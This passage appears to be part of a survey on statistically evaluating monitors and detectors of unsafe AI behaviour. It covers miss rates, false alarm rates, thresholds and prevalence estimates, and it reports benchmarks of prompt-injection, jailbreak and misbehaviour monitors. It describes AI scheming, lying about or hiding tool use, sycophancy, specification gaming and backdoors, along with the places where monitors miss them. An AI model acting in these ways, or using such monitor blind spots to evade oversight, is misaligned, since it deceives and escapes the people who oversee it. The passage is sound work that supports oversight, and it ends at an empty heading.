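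*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used this method to evaluate eight language models as monitors of other models' reasoning. Three models each answered 79 physics questions, giving 237 step-by-step solutions, and the monitors had to flag solutions that contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, keeping the three solutions to each question together. They note that treating the solutions as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

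Telling monitors the correct final answer raised their average TPR by 30 points on the 83 solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, the TPR fell by 8 points, with an interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. These 24 cases are too few to show whether knowing the answer lowers the TPR on such solutions, but they do show that it helps much less than on solutions with a wrong answer, since the interval for the difference between the two changes runs from 26 to 51 points.

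The right unit to resample depends on how the researcher built the dataset. *MemEye* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, presents each multiple-choice question with the answers in four different orders. It averages the four results and resamples whole questions, so reordering the answers doesn't make the sample look four times larger.

The cluster bootstrap fails when there are no errors to resample. If no control in the sample caused a false alarm, every resample also has an FPR of zero, and the interval has no width. A cautious researcher can apply the rule of three to the number of sources instead of the number of items.

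### Misses among the unflagged items

After deployment, reviewers normally check the items that the detector flags. The share of these that are cases is the precision in actual use, which needs no correction for the sampling design. But reviewers can't calculate the TPR from the flagged items alone, because the missed cases are all among the unflagged items.

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 items and leaves 1,000,000 unflagged. Reviewers find 100 cases among the flagged items, a precision of 10%. They also check 2,000 random unflagged items and find no cases. By the rule of three, up to 0.15% of the unflagged items could still be cases, or 1,500 missed cases. The detector might have caught only 100 of 1,600 cases, a TPR of 6%.

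The table shows how many unflagged items the reviewers would have to check, without finding a case, to be 95% confident of a higher TPR.

| Unflagged items reviewed, no cases found | Misses still possible | Lowest TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 25% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 120,000 | 25 | 80% |

Reviewing 30,000 items at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. The reviews would also probably find at least one missed case unless the TPR was well above 50%. If there were exactly 100 misses, a sample of 30,000 would contain three on average and have a 5% chance of containing none.

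If one of the 2,000 items had been a case, the TPR would still be very uncertain. The best estimate would be 500 misses and a TPR of 17%, but the exact interval would run from about 13 misses to about 2,800, so the TPR could be anywhere from 3% to 89%.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an automatic gate that is supposed to fail conversations that go wrong between customers and their company's AI agent, which takes food and drink orders. The gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but a human review of the whole batch found 23 defects. A review of only the conversations the gate flagged would have found none of them. The paper puts the upper 95% limit on the gate's TPR at 13%.

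The reason for the failure is more informative than that limit. A language model scored the conversations and often described defects in its notes. In a later set of 220 conversations, it flagged suspected bugs in 125. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule, so the scores and notes had no effect. The gate's TPR was therefore zero by design for defects that only the language model could detect, and a larger sample would not have changed that.

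Reviewers also miss cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked when a report lists no adverse events. In a check by Zhang and colleagues, two people reviewed the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one reviewer had missed.

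If reviewers recognize the same share of cases among flagged and unflagged items, their mistakes cancel out of the TPR. In the example, if they recognized only half the cases, the true counts would be double the 100 hits and the 1,500 possible misses, so the lowest TPR would still be 6%. But reviewers may be more alert when they know the detector flagged an item, and the true TPR would then be lower than it appears. Mixing flagged and unflagged items without telling reviewers which is which would reduce this problem.

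### Reviewing more of the high scores

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on unflagged items with scores just below the threshold. To estimate the total number of misses from such a sample, they have to choose items at random within each range of scores and record the fraction sampled from each range. Each reviewed item then represents a known number of unflagged items, as in a nested case-control sample.

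Suppose the reviewers check 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged items and 1,000 of the other 990,000. They find 8 cases in the first group and none in the second. Each item checked in the first group represents 10, so the estimate is 80 misses and a TPR of 100 in 180, or 56%. If those 80 were the only misses, a simple random sample of 2,000 unflagged items would probably have contained none of them.

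However, the guarantee is weaker than before. With 1,000 clean reviews in the second group, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2,970 misses there, compared with 1,500 for the simple random sample, so the TPR could be as low as about 3%. A single case in the second group would lower the estimated TPR from 56% to 9%, because it would represent 990 items.

Sampling by score thus works well if the cases the detector missed scored just below its threshold, but not if they scored very low. Choosing items for review with a second detector might help if it doesn't tend to miss the same cases, but Karne's results suggest that safety monitors often miss the same ones. Whatever score the reviewers use, every unflagged item needs some chance of selection, or the estimate leaves out part of the population.

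### Planted cases

It takes less work to measure the TPR by inserting known cases into the detector's input and counting how many it flags. If it flags all of 60 planted cases, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, and so that the TPR is at least 95%. In the example, getting an equally strong bound from random reviews would take hundreds of thousands of them. Planted cases can also test the connections between parts of the system, and they can test the reviewers if the reviewers don't know which items are planted. A few planted defects would probably have exposed the gate that made no use of its language model.

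The result applies to natural cases only if the planted ones are equally hard to detect. Yeadon and colleagues avoided planting errors because an inserted flaw may not resemble the mistakes that models actually make. Cases the detector caught in the past are a poor choice because they exclude everything it tends to miss. Cases found in other ways, such as through user complaints, are better, but they may be more obvious than the ones nobody has found. Sixty variations on one planted case do not count as 60 independent tests.

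### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

Sometimes a developer wants to know how common cases are, not which items they are. An imperfect detector can answer this if its error rates are known. The share of items it flags is

share flagged = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

and solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

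Researchers now apply it to language models used as judges, which label other models' outputs in place of people. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from a calibration set that people have also labeled. The variance of the result is approximately

[share flagged × (1 − share flagged) / n + (1 − π)²·FPR·(1 − FPR) / controls + π²·TPR·(1 − TPR) / cases] / (TPR − FPR)²

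where n is the number of items judged, and "controls" and "cases" are the numbers of each in the calibration set.

Suppose a judge flags 150 of 10,000 transcripts, or 1.5%. In the calibration set, it flagged 27 of 30 cases and 3 of 300 controls, so the estimated prevalence is (1.5% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.56%. But the exact confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.2%, which would imply a prevalence of 1.4%, to above 1.5%, at which every flag could be a false alarm. These results therefore can't establish whether the transcripts contain any cases.

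About 95% of the variance in this example comes from the FPR. The TPR contributes little because its term is multiplied by π². Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set first, then dividing the remaining labels between cases and controls to make the interval as short as possible. In this example, that would mean nearly 60 controls for every case.

If the flagged share is below the FPR, the prevalence estimate is negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless. Researchers often replace negative values with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when estimating how often reviewers of the same scientific paper make similar points. It also resamples whole papers and redraws the judge's TPR and FPR for each resample, so its intervals reflect both clustering and calibration error.

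Replacing negative estimates with zero removes errors on the low side but keeps those on the high side. In simulations, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that this made the average estimate too high when the prevalence was at most 5% and the FPR at least 5%. When both were 1%, some nominal 95% intervals contained the true prevalence only 90% or 91% of the time.

The method also requires the TPR and FPR to be the same in the calibration set as in use. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate then remains valid even if the share of cases differs, so researchers studying rare events can calibrate the judge on a case-control sample. Alternatives such as prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's average, often have lower variance but can be biased if the labeled items aren't representative. At a prevalence of 0.4%, a random set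 of 200 labels would contain no cases 45% of the time.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used LLM judges to compare two models' accuracy on exam questions and found that a judge's error rates can depend on which model's answers it grades. On biology questions, one judge's TPR minus its FPR was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3. Using one calibration for both models produced an estimate that favored the wrong model with high confidence. Even when the calibration is right, the variance grows with the inverse square of TPR minus FPR, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 makes intervals about three times as wide. Fiedler recommends checking TPR minus FPR separately for each model before sharing a calibration.

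The Rogan-Gladen estimate can't replace a check of the unflagged items, because it needs the TPR as an input. If the TPR comes from planted cases that are too easy, the estimated prevalence will be too low. Zhang and colleagues point out that the estimate also fails when the detector flags nothing, which happened with their gate. A known TPR would still allow an upper limit on prevalence. If the gate had been known to catch at least half of defective conversations, no flags in 100 conversations would have meant that at most about 6% were defective. But the gate's TPR could have been zero, so any number of the conversations could have been defective.

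## Evaluations of detectors of unsafe AI behaviour

Developers build detectors of unsafe AI behavior in several ways. A text classifier scores a prompt or a response, and one that screens for safety is often called a guard model. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that uses the monitored model's activations instead of the text. It takes very little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. A developer can also give a transcript to a second language model and ask whether anything in it is unsafe, but this takes far more compute because the second model has to process the whole transcript.

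These detectors also differ in what they treat as a case, so a TPR of 90% means something different for each. For a prompt injection detector, a case is an input containing text meant to override the model's instructions, whether or not the model follows it. For a misuse probe, a case is a request for harmful help, which the model might refuse, as it did with most of the requests in Karne's study. For a misbehavior monitor, a case is something the model itself did.

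In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes for strategic deception. Shire and Kim (2026) report in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that the AUROC on one model was above 0.998 against control responses. A threshold with an FPR of 1% on those controls missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset. But if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe with those rates would raise about ten false alarms for every deception it caught. Smith and colleagues' doubts about deception datasets in general also apply to the labels.

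### Four recent evaluations

The table compares four evaluations from 2026. All four use case-control samples, so none measures how often the behavior occurs in a deployed service.

| | What counts as a case | Test data | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMonitor-Bench | An answer or reasoning trace with misbehavior | 1,505 cases, each paired with a control | None, as monitors answer yes or no |
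| Gemini cyber probes | A prompt seeking help with a cyberattack | Separate sets of attacks and harmless prompts | Lowest weighted error on validation data |
| MOOD | A conversation in which the assistant behaves badly | 784 familiar cases, 10,235 unfamiliar cases, 2,160 controls | Flags 1% of the controls |
| PIDS-Bench | An input with a prompt injection | 2,070 cases, 1,848 ordinary controls, 1,472 difficult controls | Highest F1 on validation data with 51% cases |

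*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors. Each monitor read a task and a model's answer, sometimes with the model's reasoning, and judged whether the answer contained misbehavior. The cases include sycophancy, violations of safety rules, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be judged instead of doing the task. Every case has a matching control, a harmless answer to the same task.

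Yang and colleagues report miss rates and false alarm rates, a sensible choice for a sample that is half cases. A monitor that missed 20% of the cases and flagged 5% of the controls would have a precision of 94% on this benchmark. If one answer in 1,000 contained misbehavior, the same rates would give a precision of 1.6%. Even this lower figure assumes that the matched controls are as hard to classify as ordinary answers. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) match cases and controls even more closely to test a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger switches on. They write each prompt once with the trigger and once without it, and score the results by AUROC.

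Open-source models in AutoMonitor-Bench consistently missed more misbehavior than proprietary ones. For most monitors, a lower miss rate came with a higher false alarm rate, which Yang and colleagues consider an inherent tension between safety and usefulness. Some of these differences may only reflect how readily each model flags misbehavior. A monitor that answers yes or no has a single operating point, so two monitors with different error rates could be equally good at telling cases from controls. Asking the monitors for scores would allow a comparison at the same false alarm rate.

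The benchmark probably also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Yang and colleagues kept an example of specification gaming only if two experts agreed on it, and an example of sycophancy only if the same model had answered correctly without the misleading cue. These rules make the labels more reliable, but deployed monitors will also have to judge answers that experts disagree about.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on misbehavior that is easy to collect. It improved mainly on similar misbehavior, and not reliably on new kinds.

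### Failures the detector has not seen

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset, because it is hard to find a failure that a commercial guard model has never seen. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests the models on seven kinds of failure excluded from that dataset.

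They also tried adding a second score for how unusual a conversation is. In the table, this score is the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations and those of the safe training conversations. The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of this distance. Both columns use Gemma 2 9B and a threshold that flags 1% of safe conversations similar to the training data.

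| Failure | TPR, guard model | TPR, guard model plus distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% |
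| Average of the seven unfamiliar failures | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The paper reports that the guard model catches 38.8% of failures on average and the combination 44.8%, but these averages match the individual results only if they include the familiar failures. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the guard model catches 31.3% and the combination 38.1%. The gain from adding the distance is about as large as reported, but both detectors miss more of the unfamiliar failures than the reported averages imply. The averages also depend on which failures the researchers included. A developer worried about tool use would learn more from the separate results for lying about tools and hiding their use, where even the combination misses more than 90% of cases.

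Adding the extra score can cause many false positives that the 1% FPR doesn't reflect. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but the combination flagged 98.4%. If 1% of a service's harmless conversations were in Swahili and the rest resembled the training data, the overall FPR would be about 2% instead of 1%.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the distance measure reduced the Swahili FPR to 7.6% without lowering the average TPR. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless. However, the researchers already knew which harmless conversations were unusual. A developer would first have to find them among flagged conversations that may also include real failures.

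Feng and colleagues tested whether a guard model trained on many kinds of failure would recognize new ones. They trained models on six of the seven unfamiliar failures and tested them on the seventh. To see whether variety itself helped, they compared each model with the combined detections of separate models, each trained on only one extra failure. Training on all six together considerably improved detection of scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most of the others.

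### Validation and test data that differ

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) includes differences of this kind in its evaluation of probes for cyber misuse. The researchers trained the probes to recognize prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because requests for help with cyberdefense are common and can look very similar.

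The validation data used to choose thresholds contained only short prompts, both attacks and ordinary harmless ones. The test data also included harmless prompts that resemble attacks, conversations with several turns, much longer prompts and known jailbreaks. The probes were not trained on long prompts either, because doing so was expensive. A threshold that worked only for short prompts would therefore do badly on the test, and a developer would want to know that before deployment.

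The best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

The error in these comparisons is a weighted combination of false positive rates and miss rates, with the most weight on false positives for ordinary harmless prompts. This is a reasonable way to choose between probes, but under the expected-cost formula the weights imply an assumption about prevalence, even if nobody has estimated it. Users also can't calculate precision from the combined figure, because they would need the separate error rates.

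### Prompt injection at realistic base rates

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) do calculate precision at several base rates. They fine-tuned two language models, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, to detect prompt injections, and both had an F1 above 0.98 on the held-out test data. The last two rows of the table follow from the precisions they report.

| Harmless inputs to injections | 90:10 | 99:1 | 999:1 |
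|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, DeBERTa-v3 | 0.893 | 0.431 | 0.070 |
| Precision, DistilBERT | 0.813 | 0.284 | 0.038 |
| False alarms per hit, DeBERTa-v3 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 13 |
| False alarms per hit, DistilBERT | 0.23 | 2.5 | 25 |

The three DeBERTa-v3 precisions correspond to a positive likelihood ratio of about 75. Since the detector catches nearly 99% of the injections in the test data, its FPR must be about 1.3%. In the test data, where 53% of inputs are injections, those rates give a precision of almost 99%. To reach a precision of 50% at 999:1, the FPR would have to be about 0.1%. The test set is too small to establish an FPR that low, because even if none of the 1,848 ordinary controls caused a false alarm, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.16%.

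The threshold rule is also poorly suited to rare injections. For each detector, Shire and Kim chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data that were about half injections. When a detector makes few errors, this rule comes close to minimizing the total number of errors on those data, so at 999:1 it weights a miss about 1,000 times as heavily as a false alarm. A stricter threshold would help only a little. At an FPR of 1%, DeBERTa-v3 still catches 98.4% of injections, but its precision at 999:1 would rise only from 7% to about 9%.

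Even the 7% may be too optimistic, because harmless inputs in actual use may not resemble those in the test data. Shire and Kim also collected 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects from public datasets, and wrote another 600. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the written ones. A simple list of suspicious words and patterns raised no false alarms in the ordinary test data, but flagged 23% of these difficult prompts.

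At the threshold chosen on the validation data, DeBERTa-v3 flags 33% of the public security prompts. If 5% of a service's harmless inputs resembled those prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary test data, the model's overall FPR would be about 2.9%, and its precision at 999:1 would fall from 7% to about 3%. If the share were 20%, as it might be on a service for security analysts, precision would be a little over 1%.

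Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that would solve the problem but didn't find one. With F1 kept at or above 0.95, DeBERTa-v3's lowest FPR on the public security prompts averaged 23% over five training runs. In one run, the detector scored about a third of the difficult harmless prompts at 0.9 or higher and most of the others at 0.1 or lower. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore remove very few false positives.

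They then added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data. DeBERTa-v3's FPR fell from 48% to 0.1% on the test prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. The test prompts they had written were the most similar to the added training data. Testing the new detector only on those prompts would have led to the wrong conclusion that it rarely flagged harmless security questions.

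### Thresholds set on curated text

A threshold chosen to keep the FPR within a limit will do so only if the controls used to choose it are representative. Harmless prompts in curated collections tend to be clear, self-contained instructions, while real users paste in documents, write fragments and ask about sensitive subjects. If real users' harmless prompts get higher scores, a larger share of them will exceed the threshold.

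In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset. The table shows the results for MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and harmful prompts.

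| Protected model | Target FPR | FPR on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3 | 5% | 11.6% |
| Mistral | 5% | 27.2% |
| Vicuna | 5% | 25.2% |

With Llama 2, a linear probe had a false positive rate of 19.8% on ToxicChat, and MTK had a rate of 20.0% on WildChat, another collection of real prompts. High false positive rates are therefore not specific to MTK or to ToxicChat.

Sampling error doesn't explain the difference. When ten of 200 prompts exceed a threshold, the true false positive rate for that kind of prompt could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%, but not 20%. Sampling error would be a bigger concern for a target of 1%, where the threshold would depend on the two highest scores among the 200 prompts.

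Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the FPR closer to its target. At this threshold, the detectors missed many jailbreaks of certain kinds, sometimes despite a high AUROC. They had caught some of these at the earlier, lower threshold, because a detector that flags a quarter of harmless prompts will also flag more jailbreaks. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the FPR on prompts similar to those the detector will receive in use, and the TPR separately for each kind of jailbreak.

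Changes in the cases can also make a threshold unsuitable. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three published prompt-injection detectors so that 1% of a collection of harmless prompts exceeded them, then tested the detectors at those thresholds on other datasets, including one with injections inside emails and other documents. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the dataset.

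The detectors also gave the attacks they missed, on average, a probability of at most 1% of being attacks. Lowering the threshold slightly would not catch them, and neither would reviewing the unflagged items just below it.

Calibration error, a standard check of predicted probabilities, can be low even when a detector misses nearly all attacks. It is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the event occurs, calculated over groups of items with similar scores. Biswas found that one detector had a calibration error of only 0.062 on a whole dataset but 0.907 on its attacks alone. The dataset had 60 attacks and 778 harmless items, so the error on the attacks contributes only about 0.065 to an average over all the items. It would contribute less than 0.001 if one item in 1,000 were an attack, so a detector that misses nearly all attacks looks better when attacks are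 rarer.

### Thresholds after a model update

A probe has an additional problem because it depends on the internals of the model it protects. When a developer updates the model, the probe's scores change even if the same users send the same prompts, because those prompts now produce different activations.

Shire and Kim tested whether a probe's false positive rate changes when the language model it monitors is updated. They used 16 updates between publicly available models and repeated two of the tests on a second dataset. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the earlier model to recognize harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then ran the same probe with the same threshold on the updated model. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst test, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

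If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful and the probe caught every one, that increase would reduce the precision of the flags sent to reviewers from about 9% to 0.7%. But the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 tests, so a developer who monitored only the AUROC would have seen no sign of a problem.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. If an update raises the scores of all prompts, harmless and harmful, by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts will exceed the threshold. The prompts stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. Real updates also change the spread of the scores, and Shire and Kim needed both the mean and the spread to account for most of the changes they saw.

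Eight of the ten large increases occurred in the first of the study's two phases, which had half the tests. The phases differed in prompt format as well as in the kinds of update used, so the study can't show which kinds of update are safest.

A developer can detect the problem without new labels. Shire and Kim estimated the new FPR from the mean and spread of the scores that the updated model gave to a stored set of harmless prompts. In the first phase, across many layers of the models, this check identified 92% of the situations in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, whereas a rule based on the AUROC identified only 2%. The check also correctly cleared 90% of the other situations.

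Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the FPR back to about 1% in all nine tests of the first phase. But this restores the FPR only for prompts like the stored ones. If the stored prompts came from a curated collection such as Dolly, the new threshold could still flag several times as many real prompts as intended.

### What benchmarks leave unknown about live traffic

To predict how many false alarms a service will have, a developer needs the FPR on its harmless traffic and the frequency of the target behavior. Results on ToxicChat and WildChat are better estimates of that FPR than results on curated instructions, but neither dataset is a random sample of another company's traffic. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on random long-context traffic, which is also more realistic, but a rate measured for Gemini would not necessarily apply to a different service.

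Shire and Kim acknowledge that PIDS-Bench has neither real traffic with verified labels nor an estimate of how often people send harmless prompts about security. They say one of these would be needed to relate their results to the burden of false alarms in use. They describe a ratio of 999:1 as realistic but do not measure it, so the precision of 0.070 is a good illustration of how rarity lowers precision, but not an estimate for any particular service.

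The detector's own flags can't be used to estimate the missing prevalence, because its false positive rate is too uncertain. For DeBERTa-v3 on ordinary test inputs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.70% to 1.62%. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, this interval is about nine times as wide as the prevalence itself. Reviewing 10,000 random items would give a better estimate. If the review found ten cases, the 95% interval for the prevalence would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

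### Steps and whole transcripts

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and a monitor may score each one. An FPR of 0.1% per step sounds low. But if the monitor flags a transcript whenever any step exceeds the threshold, and false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe transcript of 200 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ = 18%

The table shows the same calculation for other rates and lengths.

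| FPR per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

False alarms are unlikely to be independent. For example, a monitor may flag many steps when an agent works on a harmless security task but none when it books a hotel. If false alarms cluster in a few transcripts, fewer transcripts will contain one. At an FPR of 0.1% per step, anywhere from 0.1% to 20% of safe 200-step transcripts could contain a false alarm. The per-step rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many transcripts people will have to review.

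The TPR also depends on whether it is measured per step or per transcript. Suppose a service has 10,000 transcripts of 200 steps each, and ten of them contain five unsafe steps each. A monitor flags 30% of unsafe steps and 0.1% of safe ones, and its errors are independent.

| | Per step | Per transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.0025% | 0.1% |
| TPR | 30% | 86% |
| FPR | 0.1% | 18% |
| Precision | 0.7% | 0.5% |

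These are two descriptions of the same monitor. The reviewers would get about 1,800 flagged transcripts, fewer than nine of them unsafe, but someone who combined the TPR per transcript with the FPR per step would conclude that the monitor catches 86% of unsafe behavior with almost no false alarms.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid this problem by defining a false alarm as an alarm at any point in a safe sequence. Their monitor checks a model's output as it appears, and raises an alarm as soon as one score crosses the threshold. To set the threshold, they need a calibration set of complete sequences with labels. If k of n safe calibration sequences would cause an alarm, their simpler rule accepts the threshold only when

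(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target FPR

Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one that catches the most unsafe sequences. With a target of 1% and 1,000 safe sequences, a threshold passes only if it raises an alarm on at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 safe sequences, no threshold passes, even one that raises no alarms.

The rule keeps the FPR at or below the target on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set could still have a higher FPR. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter rule that requires an upper confidence limit on the FPR to be below the target. By the rule of three, meeting a 1% target this way would take about 300 safe sequences without an alarm.

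Both rules kept false alarms within the target on solutions to mathematics problems and on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. They did about as well as more complicated methods and raised alarms earlier. But a weak detector can still miss many unsafe sequences when its false positive rate (FPR) is controlled. The monitor caught nearly all the unsafe sequences on one dataset, using scores from a model trained for that task, but fewer than 80% on another, using scores from Llama Guard. A comparison of different sources of scores used target FPRs from 5% to 50%, which would be far too high for monitoring rare behavior.

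The guarantee also requires the calibration sequences to come from the same distribution as those in use, including in length. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor to flag 1% of safe transcripts with 20 steps, and users then give the agent tasks that take 200 steps. If false alarms are independent and equally likely at every step, the monitor will flag almost 10% of the longer safe transcripts.

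## What an evaluation report should state

A developer can't tell that a monitor's threshold came from 20-step transcripts, or from a curated collection of prompts, unless the people who tested it say so. Medical researchers have had the same problem for decades, and have written standards that list what a study of a medical test should report. These standards cover most of what a reader needs to judge a TPR and an FPR, but less of what they need to calculate precision for a rare event.

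### Standards for medical tests and prediction models

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items to report in studies that compare a medical test with the best available method of diagnosis. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts this list for tests that use AI. The project's protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidance.

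*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist for studies of models that predict a disease or a future event, whether the models use regression or machine learning. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives readers of such studies 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Readers use their answers to the evaluation questions to rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear.

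| | Sampling | Thresholds | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD 2015 | How, where and when researchers found participants, and whether they took them consecutively, at random or by convenience | Definition and rationale, and whether researchers chose them in advance | Counts by test result and true condition, but no item on prevalence in use |
| TRIPOD+AI | Sources of training and evaluation data, and how representative they are | How researchers chose any threshold | Numbers with and without the event, and any rebalancing or recalibration |
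| PROBAST+AI | Whether the study design was appropriate and the data representative | No specific question | If researchers rebalanced the data, whether they evaluated the model on data without that correction |

Neither the 30-item STARD checklist nor the TRIPOD+AI checklist mentions matching variables or sampling fractions. Without the sampling fractions, a reader can't calculate precision in the population from the counts in a case-control sample. STARD is more helpful on spectrum effects, because researchers must report how severe the disease was in the cases and which other conditions the controls had. For a detector of unsafe AI behavior, the equivalent would be to report how blatant the unsafe behavior is in the cases and how closely the harmless transcripts resemble them.

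Both checklists are about disclosure, and Collins and colleagues say that theirs, TRIPOD+AI, does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A researcher could therefore comply with it while reporting only precision on a balanced test set, as long as the paper described the balancing. A reader using PROBAST+AI would have reason to object, because that tool includes a question about evaluation on rebalanced data.

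A single rating for a whole evaluation works poorly for case-control samples, because the same sample can give a sound estimate of TPR but a useless estimate of precision. *QUADAS-3* (Rutjes, 2026) describes a revised tool for studies of diagnostic tests in which the reader rates each estimate separately. That seems the better approach for rare events.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

The evidence suggests that reporting improved slightly after the first STARD list appeared in 2003. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies reported 1.4 more items on average after its publication (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). The list had 25 items, according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy*. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* also describes reporting as more complete after STARD. This doesn't show that the list caused the improvement,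 because journals and reviewers may have become stricter for other reasons.

Many diagnostic accuracy studies omit recommended information. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound. On average, the studies reported 19.7 of the 30 STARD items, and only five mentioned following STARD. At least 97% of the studies reported each of the first seven items, which include the study's aims and who was eligible. They must therefore have reported the other 23 items, which include the threshold, the counts and the confidence intervals, about 56% of the time on average. These figures are approximate because the raters agreed only moderately.

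McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, say that guidelines can help, especially where researchers know about them. Publishing a list of what to report is probably not enough unless someone with influence insists on it. A journal can do this for medical studies. AI developers can publish their own evaluations without anyone's approval, so pressure would have to come from customers, regulators or outside auditors.

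Poor reporting also limits tools such as PROBAST+AI. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older version of the tool because many studies lacked information on thresholds, calibration and safeguards against leaks from training to test data. Ratings made with the new version would mostly have reflected missing information rather than demonstrated bias.

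*Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity* used PROBAST+AI and rated all 22 studies at high risk of bias, often because of small samples, no test on outside data or possible data leakage. The ratings may well be fair, but identical ratings don't help readers choose between studies. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a system for scoring how completely studies report, which could at least show whether the newer checklist has any effect.

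### Two proposals from 2026

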